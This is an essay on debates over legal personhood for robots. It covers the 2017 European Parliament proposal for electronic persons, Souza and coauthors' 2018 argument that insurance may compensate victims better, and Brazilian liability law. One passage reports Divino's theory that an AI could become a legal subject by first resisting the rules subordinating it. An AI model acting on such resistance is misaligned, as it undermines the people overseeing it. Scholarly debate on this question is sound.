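# Carlos Affonso Souza on legal personhood for robots and AI systems

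## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic persons

Legal personhood is the capacity, which only the law can grant, to hold rights, owe duties, own property and answer a lawsuit in one's own name. Human beings, companies, associations and foundations all have it. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day have it too, as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Brazilian scholar Carlos Affonso Souza was among the lawyers who responded.

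Souza teaches civil and digital law at Rio de Janeiro's state university (UERJ) and directs the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio). He is also a visiting professor at the University of Ottawa and an affiliated fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project, according to the World Economic Forum's *Carlos Affonso Souza*. In the profile he supplied to the legal directory Chambers, he says he helped coordinate the researchers who supported public consultations on Brazil's internet bill of rights and its general data protection law.

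Souza discussed the Parliament's idea in *Considerações iniciais sobre inteligência artificial, ética e autonomia pessoal* (2018), an article he wrote with Danilo Doneda, Laura Schertel Mendes and Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade for the Brazilian law journal *Pensar*. The four did not sign their sections separately, so the views in it belong to all of them. They doubted that personhood is the best way to compensate people harmed by robots, but they did not rule it out.

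### Persons, things and patrimony

Civil law, the branch of law that governs dealings between private parties, divides the world into persons and things. Only persons can own things, make contracts and pay compensation, so a cyclist hit by a car can sue the driver or the manufacturer but not the car. Kurki's *Legal Personhood* starts from two classical categories of person, natural persons (human beings) and artificial persons (corporations). Brazilian law uses the term *pessoa jurídica*, or legal entity, for companies, associations and foundations.

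Each person has a patrimony, meaning the assets and debts that belong to that person and from which creditors can obtain payment. Legal entities are useful in large part because they have patrimonies of their own. A company's creditors, for example, normally collect from the company's patrimony and not from the shareholders' personal assets. A foundation is tied even more closely to its patrimony, since, as Doneda and colleagues noted, it results from setting one apart. Under existing law, a robot is a thing and has no patrimony, so there would be nothing to collect if a court ordered it to pay.

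Rules on compensation also differ in what the victim must prove. Under fault liability, the victim has to show that somebody was negligent or meant to do harm. Under strict liability, the victim needs to prove only the damage and its link to the activity or product. This is easier for victims, but the law still has to specify who pays.

### How a liability gap could arise

Problems arise when a robot keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Nathalie Nevejans, a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois in France, examined the Parliament's plans in a study for its Legal Affairs Committee, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016). She gave the example of a self-learning robot that its owner hires out to a series of shops to advertise or demonstrate products.

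Suppose this robot swings round and injures a customer in the fifth shop. Four parties could each deny responsibility, and all of their answers may be true. The manufacturer can say that the machine left the factory in good order and picked up the dangerous movement later. The programmer can say that the code worked as intended and the robot learned the movement from experience. The hire firm, which operates the robot, can produce its maintenance records and point to the shops that trained it. The fifth shop, as the current user, can point to the other four shops.

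A customer who has to prove fault then loses against each of them. The EU's product liability law of the time, Directive 85/374/EEC, did not require proof of fault, but the customer still had to prove a defect and show that it caused the injury, and a robot that has learned harmful behavior is not obviously defective. If no other rule makes anyone liable, there is a liability gap, in which someone has been harmed but nobody is legally required to pay. Doneda and colleagues similarly ask whether the company that built the robot, the company that programmed it, or a third company that uses it to serve consumers should pay.

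The size of the gap depends on the surrounding rules. Nevejans expected product liability to cover some of these cases, such as those where the robot's safety systems were deficient or the producer had given too little warning of its dangers. She proposed that the lessor of a hired robot pay unless the evidence points to someone else. That would settle the shop customer's claim without creating a new kind of person, though the lessor may end up paying for harm that results from what a customer taught the robot.

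### The resolution of 16 February 2017

The Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through Parliament, was Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group. Her first version, the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), dated 31 May, already included electronic persons. The committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), followed on 27 January. The full Parliament adopted the resolution (procedure 2015/2103(INL)) by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

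In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, adopted in 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose common definitions that take into account five characteristics of a smart robot. Such a robot acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, has at least a minor physical support, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, and is not alive in the biological sense. It also learns from experience and interaction, although Parliament marked this criterion as optional. This description excludes software with no body but could include a machine that adapts without learning. Parliament did not require anything like consciousness. It defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the world independently of external control or influence, and called this autonomy purely technological.

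Members of the Parliament took a mixed view of existing liability rules. They accepted that the law already covered cases in which someone could trace the harm to a specific human who could have foreseen and avoided it, and that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. But they said traditional rules would not suffice once a robot can take autonomous decisions, because those rules would not identify the party who must pay. They doubted that the product liability directive would solve this problem, because it covered only manufacturing defects that the victim could prove, and because a robot that learns from its own varied experience will behave in ways nobody can foresee. These objections suggest that the directive was too narrow, but they do not show that strict liability as such must fail. Members still asked the Commission to choose between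 strict liability and a "risk management" approach, under which the person best able to minimise the risk and deal with its consequences pays, whether or not that person was negligent.

Paragraph 59 contains the passage that made the resolution famous. In it the European Parliament called on the Commission, when it assessed the impact of any future law, to explore "all possible legal solutions", and listed six:

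- (a) compulsory insurance for specific categories of robots, which producers or owners would take out, much as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund, with a role beyond paying for damage that no insurance covers;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contribute to a compensation fund, or who jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category, and between a single fee when a robot enters the market and regular payments during its lifetime;
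- (e) an individual registration number in a Union register, so that anyone dealing with a robot could look up its fund, the limits of the fund's liability for damage to property, and the names and functions of the contributors;
- (f) "in the long run", a specific legal status, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be electronic persons responsible for making good the damage they cause, with electronic personhood possibly applying wherever robots take autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

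Points (a) to (e) together provide money for victims, a list of contributors and a public register, none of which requires the robot to be a person. Point (f) adds that the robot itself would owe the debt. Members did not specify where its assets would come from.

Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament said that under any solution, except in cases of damage to property, a victim should not recover less merely because a machine caused the harm. This leaves little room for the limited liability in point (c) unless a fund or an insurer makes up the difference. Parliament also wrote that, at least for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

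The resolution was not law. The Parliament cannot propose EU legislation, so it used its power under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to ask the Commission to propose a directive. The Commission could decline if it gave reasons, as EUbusiness reported before the vote. The Parliament's request did not include electronic personhood. The annex listing what it wanted in the directive covers registration, compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund, while electronic persons appear only in paragraph 59, among the options for study.

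The Commission's first response was cautious. The European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017) records the debate on the eve of the vote. Commissioner Carlos Moedas replied that several EU laws already applied to robots and that the Commission was evaluating the product liability directive. He wanted wider consultation and analysis before reaching any conclusion on new legislation.

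### Delvaux's comparison with companies

In an interview that EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots* carried in English, Delvaux described a limited "e-personality", at least for compensation, similar to what companies have. She added that "it is not for tomorrow". She said the immediate task was to create a legal framework for robots already on the market or due within ten to fifteen years. The European Parliament's *Robôs* (2017), the Portuguese version, dates the interview to 12 January 2017, five weeks before the vote.

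Her comparison answers the common objection that robots are not human. A company can own property and appear in court although nobody mistakes it for a human being, so a robot could in principle do the same. In the plenary debate, Delvaux began by insisting that there was no question of equating robots with humans. Dita Charanzová, who spoke for the internal market committee, still rejected electronic persons because robots are not humans, and said that to think otherwise was "pure science fiction". Kaja Kallas, for the industry committee, objected to both strict liability and electronic personhood. She argued that people would not become active and responsible users if the law shifted all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers.

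The analogy with companies is weaker on money, because a robot has no shareholders to provide capital in expectation of a return and no directors to decide how to use it. Delvaux came closest to addressing this gap a year later, in Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018). She explained that e-personality could be used to raise a fund for victims when a robot's autonomy meant that nobody was liable for an accident. She credited the proposal to several experts, including the Pisa professor Andrea Bertolini and the Paris lawyer Alain Bensoussan. She also relayed a warning from consumer associations that companies might escape responsibility for their products and take bigger risks. By then she preferred risk management combined with compulsory insurance.

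### What the Nevejans study recommended

Doneda and colleagues described the Nevejans study as the basis of the resolution. This is misleading on electronic personhood, because Nevejans opposed the idea. She finished her manuscript in October 2016, almost five months after Delvaux's draft, and criticised that draft paragraph by paragraph. She called personhood for autonomous robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

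Nevejans's main argument was that legal entities can act in law only because human beings stand behind them and represent them. If a human also stands behind the electronic person, she argued, the law has built an elaborate fiction to no purpose. Otherwise the robot must act for itself, which is impossible for a machine with no consciousness, feelings or will of its own. That impossibility is hard to dispute for the robots of 2016. It is less certain that the fiction would serve no purpose, since companies are also fictions with humans behind them, and they are useful because they keep one patrimony separate from another. To show that an electronic person would be pointless, one has to show that a simpler legal device could do as much for victims as a separate patrimony for the robot.

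Nevejans also argued briefly that, since robot personhood would mainly serve to make someone liable for damage, an insurance scheme, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively. She wanted only physical persons to be liable, through various insurance mechanisms, and asked the Parliament to drop the phrase "robots' liability" because it suggested that the machine itself might be liable.

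Nevejans also worried that personhood might lead to further claims, asking whether a farm robot with rights could demand leave, or a care robot a salary. This objection applies more to the draft she was reviewing than to the resolution that passed. Delvaux's draft, as Nevejans quoted it, spoke of electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations". The adopted version omits those words and adds "in the long run" and "possibly". The draft would also have reduced other parties' responsibility as a robot's learning capacity or autonomy grew, whereas the resolution increases the responsibility of whoever trained it. Both changes move towards Nevejans's position, but this does not prove that her study caused them.

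The four authors' conclusion from the study that civil liability had driven the European debate was better supported. Nevejans took the main purpose of electronic personhood to be compensating for damage, Delvaux presented it the same way, and the Parliament had resolved to start with civil liability.

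## The 2018 argument that personhood may not be the best way to compensate victims

Robots occupy about three pages of the *Pensar* article. Much of the rest concerns automated decisions about people, where the Portuguese word *personalidade* mostly refers to something that human beings have and a bad algorithm can harm. Doneda and colleagues give the example of a Black American businessman whose card company cut his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800 because he had shopped in stores popular with people who had poor credit histories. The pages on robots use the word to mean legal personhood and discuss whether a machine could have it.

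They start with everyday software, such as music recommendations, social media feeds and traffic apps. They think the legal questions become more interesting once such software is built into a robot and acts on the world around it.

### Calo's three features and Balkin's reply

The four authors draw on Ryan Calo to explain what is new about robots. Calo, an American law professor, in 2015 compared robotics with the legal debates about the internet and picked out three features of robots: a physical body, emergent behaviour and social value.

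A robot with a body can injure people, which software on a screen cannot do directly. Doneda and colleagues remark that this damage is not virtual. They add that people empathize more easily with a robot that looks human, and that this empathy may lead them to believe it deserves some special legal protection.

Emergent behaviour is a robot's capacity to act in ways its makers did not specifically foresee, because it learns and adapts to circumstances. Calo preferred this term to "autonomy" because no machine was yet completely autonomous. The choice matters for liability because calling a decision autonomous partly suggests that the robot is to blame, while "emergent behaviour" only describes the difficulty of predicting what the machine will do. That difficulty makes fault liability hard to apply, since proving negligence usually means showing that somebody could have foreseen the harm,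 but it does not follow that the robot should pay compensation.

Calo uses the term "social value" to describe how people respond socially to robots in a way they don't to other objects. The more a robot resembles a human, the stronger this response. The four authors then ask whether something that has a body, shows emergent behaviour and affects people's feelings in this way should have some form of legal personhood.

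Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, replied to Calo that the idea of social value needed more thought. According to Doneda and colleagues, Balkin described a "substitution effect", in which people replace a human with a machine for one particular function, such as opening a door, driving a car or booking a hairdresser's appointment. The robot does not replace a whole human being, and Balkin did not expect people simply to confuse robots with humans and therefore grant them personhood. Doneda and colleagues add that a robot able to do all of these things was still a long way off.

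Unlike that forecast, Balkin's legal point does not depend on the technology of 2018. A robot that drives has to fit into the rules on collisions and insurance but, unlike a human driver, it needs no place in the law of marriage or inheritance. Even a machine with many skills would raise these questions one function at a time. Still, the law can grant partial personhood. A company can own property but cannot marry, and Delvaux had a similarly limited status in mind. Balkin's reply is therefore a stronger argument against treating robots like human beings than against a narrow electronic personhood.

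The four authors also consider the argument that people build robots, so a robot only ever carries out commands, which would quickly end the discussion. But they expect that as machines find more complex solutions to problems, lawyers will have to work out what an intelligent robot is and how the law should respond to it. They mention Japan's national robot strategy, in which the economy ministry set the goal of a "robot barrier-free society" where people and robots cooperate every day.

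### Why compare a robot with a foundation?

Doneda and colleagues ask why a legal system that grants personhood to a foundation, which consists of assets somebody has set apart, should not also grant it to an intelligent robot.

A foundation is a better comparison than a company for defending electronic personhood. A company has shareholders and an association has members, so a sceptic can say that the law is really dealing with those people. A foundation has no shareholders or members; a donor gives assets and sets a purpose, and the assets then belong to the foundation. If the law can treat an endowment as a person, a robot's lack of a mind cannot be enough to disqualify it.

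The comparison with foundations is weaker when it comes to money. A foundation already has assets when the law makes it a person, whereas a robot would become a person first and somebody would have to supply its assets afterwards.

The authors' doubts follow from the foundation question. They observe that in Europe personhood had come up much more as a way to repair damage than as the result of a wider discussion about what an intelligent robot is and what legal status it should have. They ask who would manage the robot's patrimony, and whether a broad form of insurance would not protect the victim more efficiently than a new category of legal entity. They give each question one sentence and do not develop either.

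### A delivery robot and a R$200,000 injury

A hypothetical case shows why the question about insurance matters. A delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and causes R$200,000 in damages. The robot is an electronic person whose only assets are the R$50,000 that the delivery company had to deposit before putting it on the street. A court orders the robot to pay, but the pedestrian collects only R$50,000.

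If the robot's liability replaces the company's, the pedestrian bears the other R$150,000 herself. If the company remains liable alongside the robot, she can claim that amount from it, but then three quarters of her money comes from the same party that would have paid if the robot were not a legal person.

Now suppose the robot is a thing, and the company is liable for the injury and has insurance covering the whole loss. The pedestrian receives R$200,000. The company paid for this through its premiums, and its customers probably paid part of those premiums through higher delivery charges.

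| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Pedestrian receives | Pedestrian's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is a person with R$50,000; company not liable | Company, through the deposit | R$50,000 | R$150,000 |
| Robot is a person with R$50,000; company liable for the rest | Company, through the deposit and its other assets | R$200,000, if the company can pay | None, if the company can pay |
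| Robot is a thing; company liable and fully insured | Company, through premiums | R$200,000 | None |
| Robot is a person and fully insured | Company, through premiums | R$200,000 | None |

Insurance also makes better use of the money. If there were 1,000 of these robots and one accident of this size each year, deposits of R$50,000 per robot would tie up R$50 million, nearly all of it for robots that hurt nobody that year. The pedestrian would still be R$150,000 short, because the separation of patrimonies that makes companies attractive to investors would let her collect only from the robot that hit her. The next person injured by that robot would find its account empty. An insurer could pay the pedestrian in full by charging about R$200 per robot per year, plus its own costs and profit.

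These results depend partly on the amounts of money involved. An insurance policy capped at R$50,000 would leave the pedestrian with the same shortfall as a claim against the underfunded robot-person, and a robot-person with R$200,000 could pay her in full.

A harder problem for the insurance argument is that ordinary liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable. In a liability gap nobody is liable, so the insurer owes nothing. Insurance closes the gap only if the law also makes somebody strictly liable, or if the policy pays victims regardless of liability. Doneda and colleagues may have meant the second kind of policy by a "broad" form of insurance, but they do not define it.

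Electronic personhood would close the gap by making the robot the debtor, so that the robot's insurer would have to pay. This is probably the best argument for personhood as a means of compensation. But a rule making the delivery company strictly liable would likewise require the company's insurer to pay, and the company is already a legal person.

### How well the objections hold up

The question of who would manage the robot's assets is a weaker objection than it first seems, because companies and foundations need human managers too, and the law could require the same of a robot. The manager's incentives are still a practical worry. If the delivery company managed the robot's account, it would have good reason to keep the balance as low as the law allowed, since any money left there would be available to accident victims and not to the company. Lawmakers would need to set rules on minimum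 assets and withdrawals, and somebody would have to enforce them for every robot. This would make electronic personhood more expensive to run, but not unworkable.

A weaker form of the insurance objection still holds. Personhood would add little for victims, though it would not necessarily leave them worse off. A lawmaker could require every robot-person to carry insurance, and the pedestrian would then receive exactly what she would receive from an insured company, as the last row of the table shows. Personhood would also give her a single defendant, but so would strict liability for a registered owner.

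A company could also use electronic persons with little money to shield itself from liability for its risky machines, the kind of escape the consumer associations had warned Delvaux about. Sergio Negri, another Brazilian legal scholar, makes a related objection in *Robôs como pessoas* (2020). He argues that the pragmatic case for robot personhood copies the model of the limited company and ignores the problems in how companies became legal persons.

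The contrast between personhood and insurance is weaker as a criticism of the European Parliament. Doneda and colleagues present electronic personhood as the solution Parliament had suggested, then note that the resolution also mentions compulsory registration and insurance. But the resolution listed both personhood and insurance among the options for study, and the Commission was free to combine them. They also leave out the compensation fund, which would matter to anyone injured by an uninsured robot. Their argument works best against the belief that personhood alone would get victims paid, a belief Parliament had not adopted.

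They also observe that the European idea was a device for compensation, not an account of what a robot is. This is hardly an objection on its own, because the law often creates persons for limited purposes without any theory of their nature. The authors come close to conceding this when they write that strictly patrimonial concerns lay behind the idea of robot personhood, and that such concerns also did much to bring about companies and foundations. To turn the observation into an objection, they need some difference between robots and companies that makes a purely financial status inadequate for robots, and for this they return to Calo's idea of social value.

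### Care robots, sex robots and animals

Doneda and colleagues argue that intelligent robots, unlike companies and foundations, can interact with humans in a special way. People might become attached to a machine that lifts them out of bed in a way they do not to a foundation's assets. Doneda and colleagues also point out that a foundation has no body, while Parliament's definition of a smart robot requires one. A lawyer who thinks of the electronic person as one more legal entity may therefore miss non-financial consequences.

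Their first example is the care robot, which looks after elderly or sick people. They ask whether a patient has a right not to be treated or cared for by a robot. The question arises because some people may feel uncomfortable in non-human company, and the authors think it becomes more urgent as AI does more medical diagnosis. Compensation rules do not address this problem, since a patient may object to a robot that has never harmed anyone. But the question is about the patient's rights, and it would arise in much the same form if the robot were not a legal person.

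The example of animals bears more directly on legal status. Civil lawyers have traditionally classed animals as things, specifically as goods that move by themselves (*semoventes*). The authors note that France and Portugal had recently changed their laws to recognise animals as sentient beings, and ask whether the same reasoning could apply to intelligent robots.

The reform is useful to them because it shows that a legislator can move something out of the ordinary category of things without making it a person. Its obvious weakness as a precedent for robots is that animals can suffer, and nobody had shown that the robots of 2018 could. The new status also did not make animals responsible for damage. In both countries, someone bitten by a dog still claims from a human being. Eduardo Nunes de Souza, a different scholar from Carlos Affonso Souza, makes the more general point in *Dilemas atuais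 do conceito jurídico de personalidade* (2020) that making something a person is not the same as giving it more legal protection.

The authors raise two opposing considerations about sex robots. The robots might help people with severe mobility problems, but the more closely they resemble human beings, the more their manufacture and use may reinforce ideas about women's role in society and about subordination. Both considerations concern human welfare, and neither shows whether a robot should be a legal person. Personhood could conceivably make the worry about subordination worse, since the law would recognize as a person something built never to refuse. The authors do not make this argument and say only that sex makes the debate about robots' legal personhood more complex.

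Balkin's reply raises a difficulty that they leave unresolved. If people accept robots as substitutes only for particular functions, their social response may be equally limited. A patient might grow fond of a care robot and still regard it as equipment. Social value would then justify specific rules on consent, privacy or design, but it would not help a lawmaker much in deciding on personhood. The examples show that the comparison with companies is incomplete, but not whether the missing part favours electronic personhood or counts against it.

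### A doubtful remedy and a serious prospect

The authors write that creating a separate legal personhood does not seem to be "a única (e quiçá a melhor)" way (the only, and perhaps the best, way) to deal with damage caused by intelligent robots. They deny that it is the only solution but merely doubt that it is the best. A few paragraphs later, they describe personhood as a solution that "desponta seriamente no horizonte" (is seriously coming into view), even if its sole purpose is to give the machine a patrimony from which to compensate victims.

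The two statements are compatible, though slightly in tension. The authors doubt the main European argument for electronic personhood and offer no other argument for it. They keep the possibility open because they think lawyers had so far studied it too narrowly. They call for an investigation that goes beyond civil liability and examines what giving robots personhood would mean within the legal system.

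Doneda and colleagues' general approach to AI helps explain this reluctance to decide. In the article's introduction, they suggest looking to ethics for solutions that might later become legislation if the need arises. On robots, they propose starting with human relationships, which they say are, "curiosamente" (curiously), a way to understand the robots' future.

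## How the argument fits Brazilian civil law

On 16 October 2018, Carlos Affonso Souza gave a talk on regulating AI to a committee of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. The sixth of eight points in his slides, *Inteligência Artificial & Regulação*, was that Brazilian law already contains important elements on liability and data protection. He named the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code, which supply general rules on liability, and the Marco Civil da Internet (the internet bill of rights) and the general data protection law (LGPD), which supply specific ones.

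The slides do not mention robot personhood, so any link to that debate is an inference. The inference is modest, because a lawyer who thinks existing statutes deal with much of the problem has less reason to want a new kind of legal person. But Souza did not tell the deputies that existing law was enough. He listed a liability regime that balances innovation and protection among the subjects of national AI strategies, and he asked whether companies have a duty to disclose that an automated call involves a non-human.

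He also quoted article 19 of the Marco Civil, which made platforms liable for users' content only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held that article partly unconstitutional, so platforms can now be liable in many cases for unlawful content they leave up after a private notice. Someone with a physical injury, such as a broken leg, would rely mainly on the two codes, because article 19 concerns online content and the LGPD concerns personal data, such as the video a robot records in the street.

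### The delivery robot under the two codes

Four provisions could give the pedestrian with the R$200,000 injury a claim without proof of fault.

| Provision | Who pays | What triggers liability | Where her claim could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, article 927, sole paragraph | Whoever carries on the activity | The activity by its nature creates a risk to other people's rights | The court may not consider robot deliveries risky by nature |
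| Civil Code, article 931 | Businesses | Products they put into circulation cause damage | The delivery company may only use the robot, not put it into circulation |
| Consumer Defence Code, article 12 | Manufacturer, producer, builder or importer | A defect in the product, or inadequate information about its risks | The manufacturer proves that there was no defect |
| Consumer Defence Code, article 14 | Service supplier | A defect in the service, or inadequate information about its risks | The delivery company proves that there was no defect |

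The pedestrian did not buy anything, but article 17 of the Consumer Defence Code treats every victim of such an accident as a consumer. The article is easy to apply if the robot was taking a meal to a customer. If the robot was carrying parts between two factories, the company could argue that no consumer service was involved, and the pedestrian might have to rely on the Civil Code.

Brazil's consumer rules favour victims more than the 1985 European directive, which required the victim to prove the defect. In Brazil, the supplier has to prove that there was no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame. This matters a great deal when a robot that learns swerves into a pedestrian and nobody can explain why, because the company will struggle to prove that the robot had no defect, which helps the pedestrian's claim.

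The company might still succeed. A product or service is defective when it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect, given factors such as its foreseeable risks and when the supplier provided it. Suppose the robot's records show that it was moving at walking pace and braked as soon as the pedestrian stepped out from behind a van. A court could find that the delivery service was as safe as people could legitimately expect. The manufacturer could also argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory, although the pedestrian could reply that a robot able to learn dangerous habits on a public pavement was badly designed.

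She also has to show that the robot caused her injury. If she fell on broken paving while backing away from a robot that never touched her, the company will blame the paving. In a consumer case, the judge may shift the burden of proof to the supplier under article 6 of the Consumer Defence Code, but she cannot count on the judge doing so.

The robot's unpredictability raises another problem of causation. In his 2020 article, Eduardo Nunes de Souza compares it with development risk, the risk that a product has dangers nobody could have discovered when the producer released it. Lawyers disagree about whether the producer should pay for the harm these dangers cost others, or whether they count as chance events that break the chain of causation. Nunes de Souza expects the same dispute over behaviour a robot has taught itself, and thinks the answer depends largely on a political choice, which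 he would prefer the legislature to make. He also points out that courts already deal with a similar problem when an animal injures someone. Under article 936 of the Civil Code, the animal's owner or keeper has to pay unless the victim was at fault or an irresistible outside event caused the harm.

Nunes de Souza adds that a robot's makers should not be able to present its "autonomous" conduct as the act of a third party. This points to a risk of electronic personhood that the *Pensar* article did not mention. As long as the robot is a thing, it cannot be the third party whose exclusive fault releases a supplier from liability. If it became a person, the delivery company could at least try to argue that the robot alone was to blame. Legislators could rule out that defence, but they might overlook it.

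If the company proves that its service was not defective, the pedestrian's best option is probably article 927, which does not require a defect. The activity must instead be risky by nature. A court would readily find that transporting explosives qualifies, but it might hesitate over a small robot that delivers pizzas at walking pace. Article 931 does not mention a defect either, but courts could still require one, and the article fits the manufacturer better than a company that only operates the robot. If none of these strict liability rules applies, she has to prove fault.

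The liability gap that worried the European Parliament is therefore smaller in Brazilian law, but it still exists. Strict liability also creates an obligation that ordinary liability insurance can cover, which strengthens the *Pensar* paper's case for preferring insurance. But none of the four provisions requires the delivery company to buy insurance, so the pedestrian could still win her case against a company that cannot pay.

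### Why a robot counts as a thing

The Civil Code gives legal personhood to human beings from live birth. It then lists legal entities, both public (such as states and municipalities) and private (such as associations, companies, foundations, religious organisations and political parties). A private entity comes into existence when its founders enter its constitution in the public register. In *Pessoa e sujeito de direito*, Ehrhardt Júnior and Silva (2021) treat the list of persons as closed. On their reading, a judge could not add robots by analogy with foundations, so the *Pensar* paper's comparison of the two is useful only to a legislator.

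Things are easier to define. Under Article 82 of the Civil Code, movable goods are those that can move by themselves or be moved by an outside force without changing their substance. Nunes de Souza notes that the Code has no special category for animals. They therefore fall under this definition, as does a delivery robot.

The condominium of an apartment building and the estate of a dead person are harder to classify, because both can go to court in Brazil although neither is a legal person. Ehrhardt Júnior and Silva describe them as subjects of law without personhood, which can hold the limited rights and duties that suit their purpose. Nunes de Souza considers such a subject a contradiction in terms. In his view, the rights belong to the apartment owners or the heirs, and the law gives the condominium or estate only the capacity to litigate because that is all such an entity needs.

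The disagreement affects what Congress could do about robots. If Ehrhardt Júnior and Silva are right, it could give a robot a few duties of its own without making it a person. If Nunes de Souza is right, it could let the pedestrian name the robot as a defendant, but a person would have to be legally responsible. Either way, she won't be compensated unless somebody provides the money.

### Personhood or liability?

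Nunes de Souza argues that proposals for robot personhood are really attempts to solve a problem of civil liability. He quotes the *Pensar* article on the European debate and on insurance, but his conclusion is firmer than the article's. He sees no technical or moral ground for granting a machine personhood, even if it became so autonomous that its acts broke the chain of causation.

His main reason is that lawmakers have mostly used legal entities to limit what the people behind them can lose. He argues that it would be difficult to require each robot to have enough assets to cover the damage it might do, because nobody knows how much that would be, and a high minimum would keep small firms out of the market. If the minimum were R$200,000 per robot, a start-up with ten delivery robots would have to set aside R$2 million.

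If the law accepted a lower minimum, courts would soon be asked to disregard the robot's legal personality and make the company pay. Brazilian courts can already do this with companies under the doctrine of *desconsideração da personalidade jurídica* (disregard of legal personality), which remains controversial. Nunes de Souza sees no advantage in extending that controversy to robots.

Souza prefers the solution that civil law countries adopted for industrial accidents around 1900, when they introduced strict liability and then relied increasingly on insurance. Industry kept growing, and he cites this in reply to people who say that making developers liable would stifle innovation. The history shows that strict liability need not stop technical progress, though it may still have drawbacks.

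He is less convincing when he says that a legally responsible person can always be found, even if one machine built another. Someone will have designed, sold or profited from the robot, but the pedestrian also needs a rule that makes this person pay, and Nunes de Souza's own discussion of causation shows that such a rule may be missing. The legislature could still supply one without creating a new kind of legal person.

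Ehrhardt Júnior and Silva reach a similar result by asking whether personhood is proportionate, meaning whether a less burdensome measure would achieve the same purpose. They think compulsory insurance would. They add that a company's personhood serves its members, while a robot's would serve no such human interest. This is not quite right, because the delivery company would have an obvious interest in confining its losses to the robot's account. But a legislator has little reason to put that interest ahead of the pedestrian's.

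For now, they classify AI as a thing, but they do not think Brazil should dismiss the European proposal altogether. Their position is close to that of the *Pensar* article, which they do not cite, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

### What is wrong with the company model

Negri pays more attention to the people whom limited liability already harms. A bank that lends to a company knows it may not be able to collect from the shareholders, so it can charge more interest or ask for a guarantee. People whose land a mining company pollutes had no chance to negotiate. The pedestrian is in the same position, because she never agreed to accept the robot's limited assets as security.

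He also finds a single category of electronic person too abstract, because it would cover surgical robots, military drones, delivery vehicles and companions for elderly people, which create very different risks. He wants liability rules suited to each use and each kind of damage. The European Parliament's option of a separate fund for each category of robot would have met part of this objection.

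Negri also accuses the Parliament of confusing personhood with the separation of assets. A fund for victims does not need a new legal person, because the law has other ways to set assets aside for a purpose. In Brazil, for example, a developer can place the land and money for one apartment project in a separate pool, the *patrimônio de afetação*, which is liable only for that project's debts. The developer still owns the assets, and the pool is not a legal person.

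A separate patrimony is therefore no reason to create electronic persons. Congress could require the delivery company to keep a similar pool for accident victims, beyond the reach of its other creditors, and leave the company liable for any remaining damages. The pedestrian would have some protection if the company went bankrupt, and the robot would still be a thing. Negri does not present separate assets as the main solution, and a pool that was too small would have the same weakness as the robot's deposit.

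In *Robot as Legal Person* (2021), the English version of his argument, Avila Negri distinguishes whether AI can be a legal person from whether it should be. He sees no conceptual barrier to AI personhood, since companies are already legal persons, but he argues that this does not make it a good idea. He describes the legal entity as a mental shortcut that lets lawyers treat complicated relations among shareholders, managers and creditors as the acts of one person. The danger with robots is that the shortcut hides the programmers and businesses that should pay. Both versions cite the *Pensar* article, but only on emergent behaviour, so the citations are not evidence that its argument about compensation influenced him.

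### Two Brazilian arguments for robot persons

Marco Aurélio de Castro Júnior defended robot personhood in a doctoral thesis at the Federal University of Bahia in 2009, eight years before the European resolution. In the passages that Ehrhardt Júnior and Silva quote, he argues that if we find another being with the same elements that make humans persons, logic requires us to give it the same status. This argument does not depend on compensation. He thought Brazilian and Portuguese law had made this possible by removing adjectives from their definitions of a person. He also proposed grades of status. Simple robots would remain things, others would have limited capacity and need human involvement in critical decisions, and the most advanced would have the full capacity of adult humans.

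The argument from the wording of the law is weak, because the Civil Code still ties the personhood of individuals to live birth. The argument from likeness is harder to dismiss. Nunes de Souza objects that if consciousness or free will decided who counts as human in law, people in a coma could lose their protection, which would violate the human dignity at the centre of Brazil's constitution. This is a good reason not to make such attributes a condition of human rights, but it does not refute the view that being human is enough and that having the same attributes might also be enough.

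He also warns opponents of robot personhood against relying on what machines lack, since a future machine might appear to have it. This warning applies to Nevejans, who based much of her case on robots' lack of consciousness. Ehrhardt Júnior and Silva reject such arguments because companies also have no soul or feelings, yet the law makes them persons.

In *Inteligência Artificial como sujeito de direito*, Divino (2021) makes a more demanding case for AI. Drawing on the French philosopher Michel Foucault and others, he argues that an AI could become a subject of law only by first resisting the rules that subordinate it, then winning recognition from human society, and finally claiming rights of its own. In his abstract, he assigns this last step to artificial general intelligence, which would roughly match human abilities, but in a footnote he says that only a superintelligence, which would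 far exceed them, could meet the requirements.

Divino makes self-consciousness a basic requirement for personhood. A court would find this difficult to apply, because a machine trained on human writing could produce an eloquent demand for rights whether or not it was conscious. His theory also does not support the European Parliament's reason for considering electronic persons. He says granting personhood merely to allocate damages would skip the earlier steps, and might let businesses evade liability or distort the economic risks of their activities.

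Negri is more concerned that Brazil, which has often followed foreign legal models, could adopt electronic personhood if the United States or the European Union did. He argues that the country should first secure human rights for the many people who have them only on paper, and that legal personhood for robots can perhaps wait.

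## Liability laws in Europe and Brazil from 2018 to 2026

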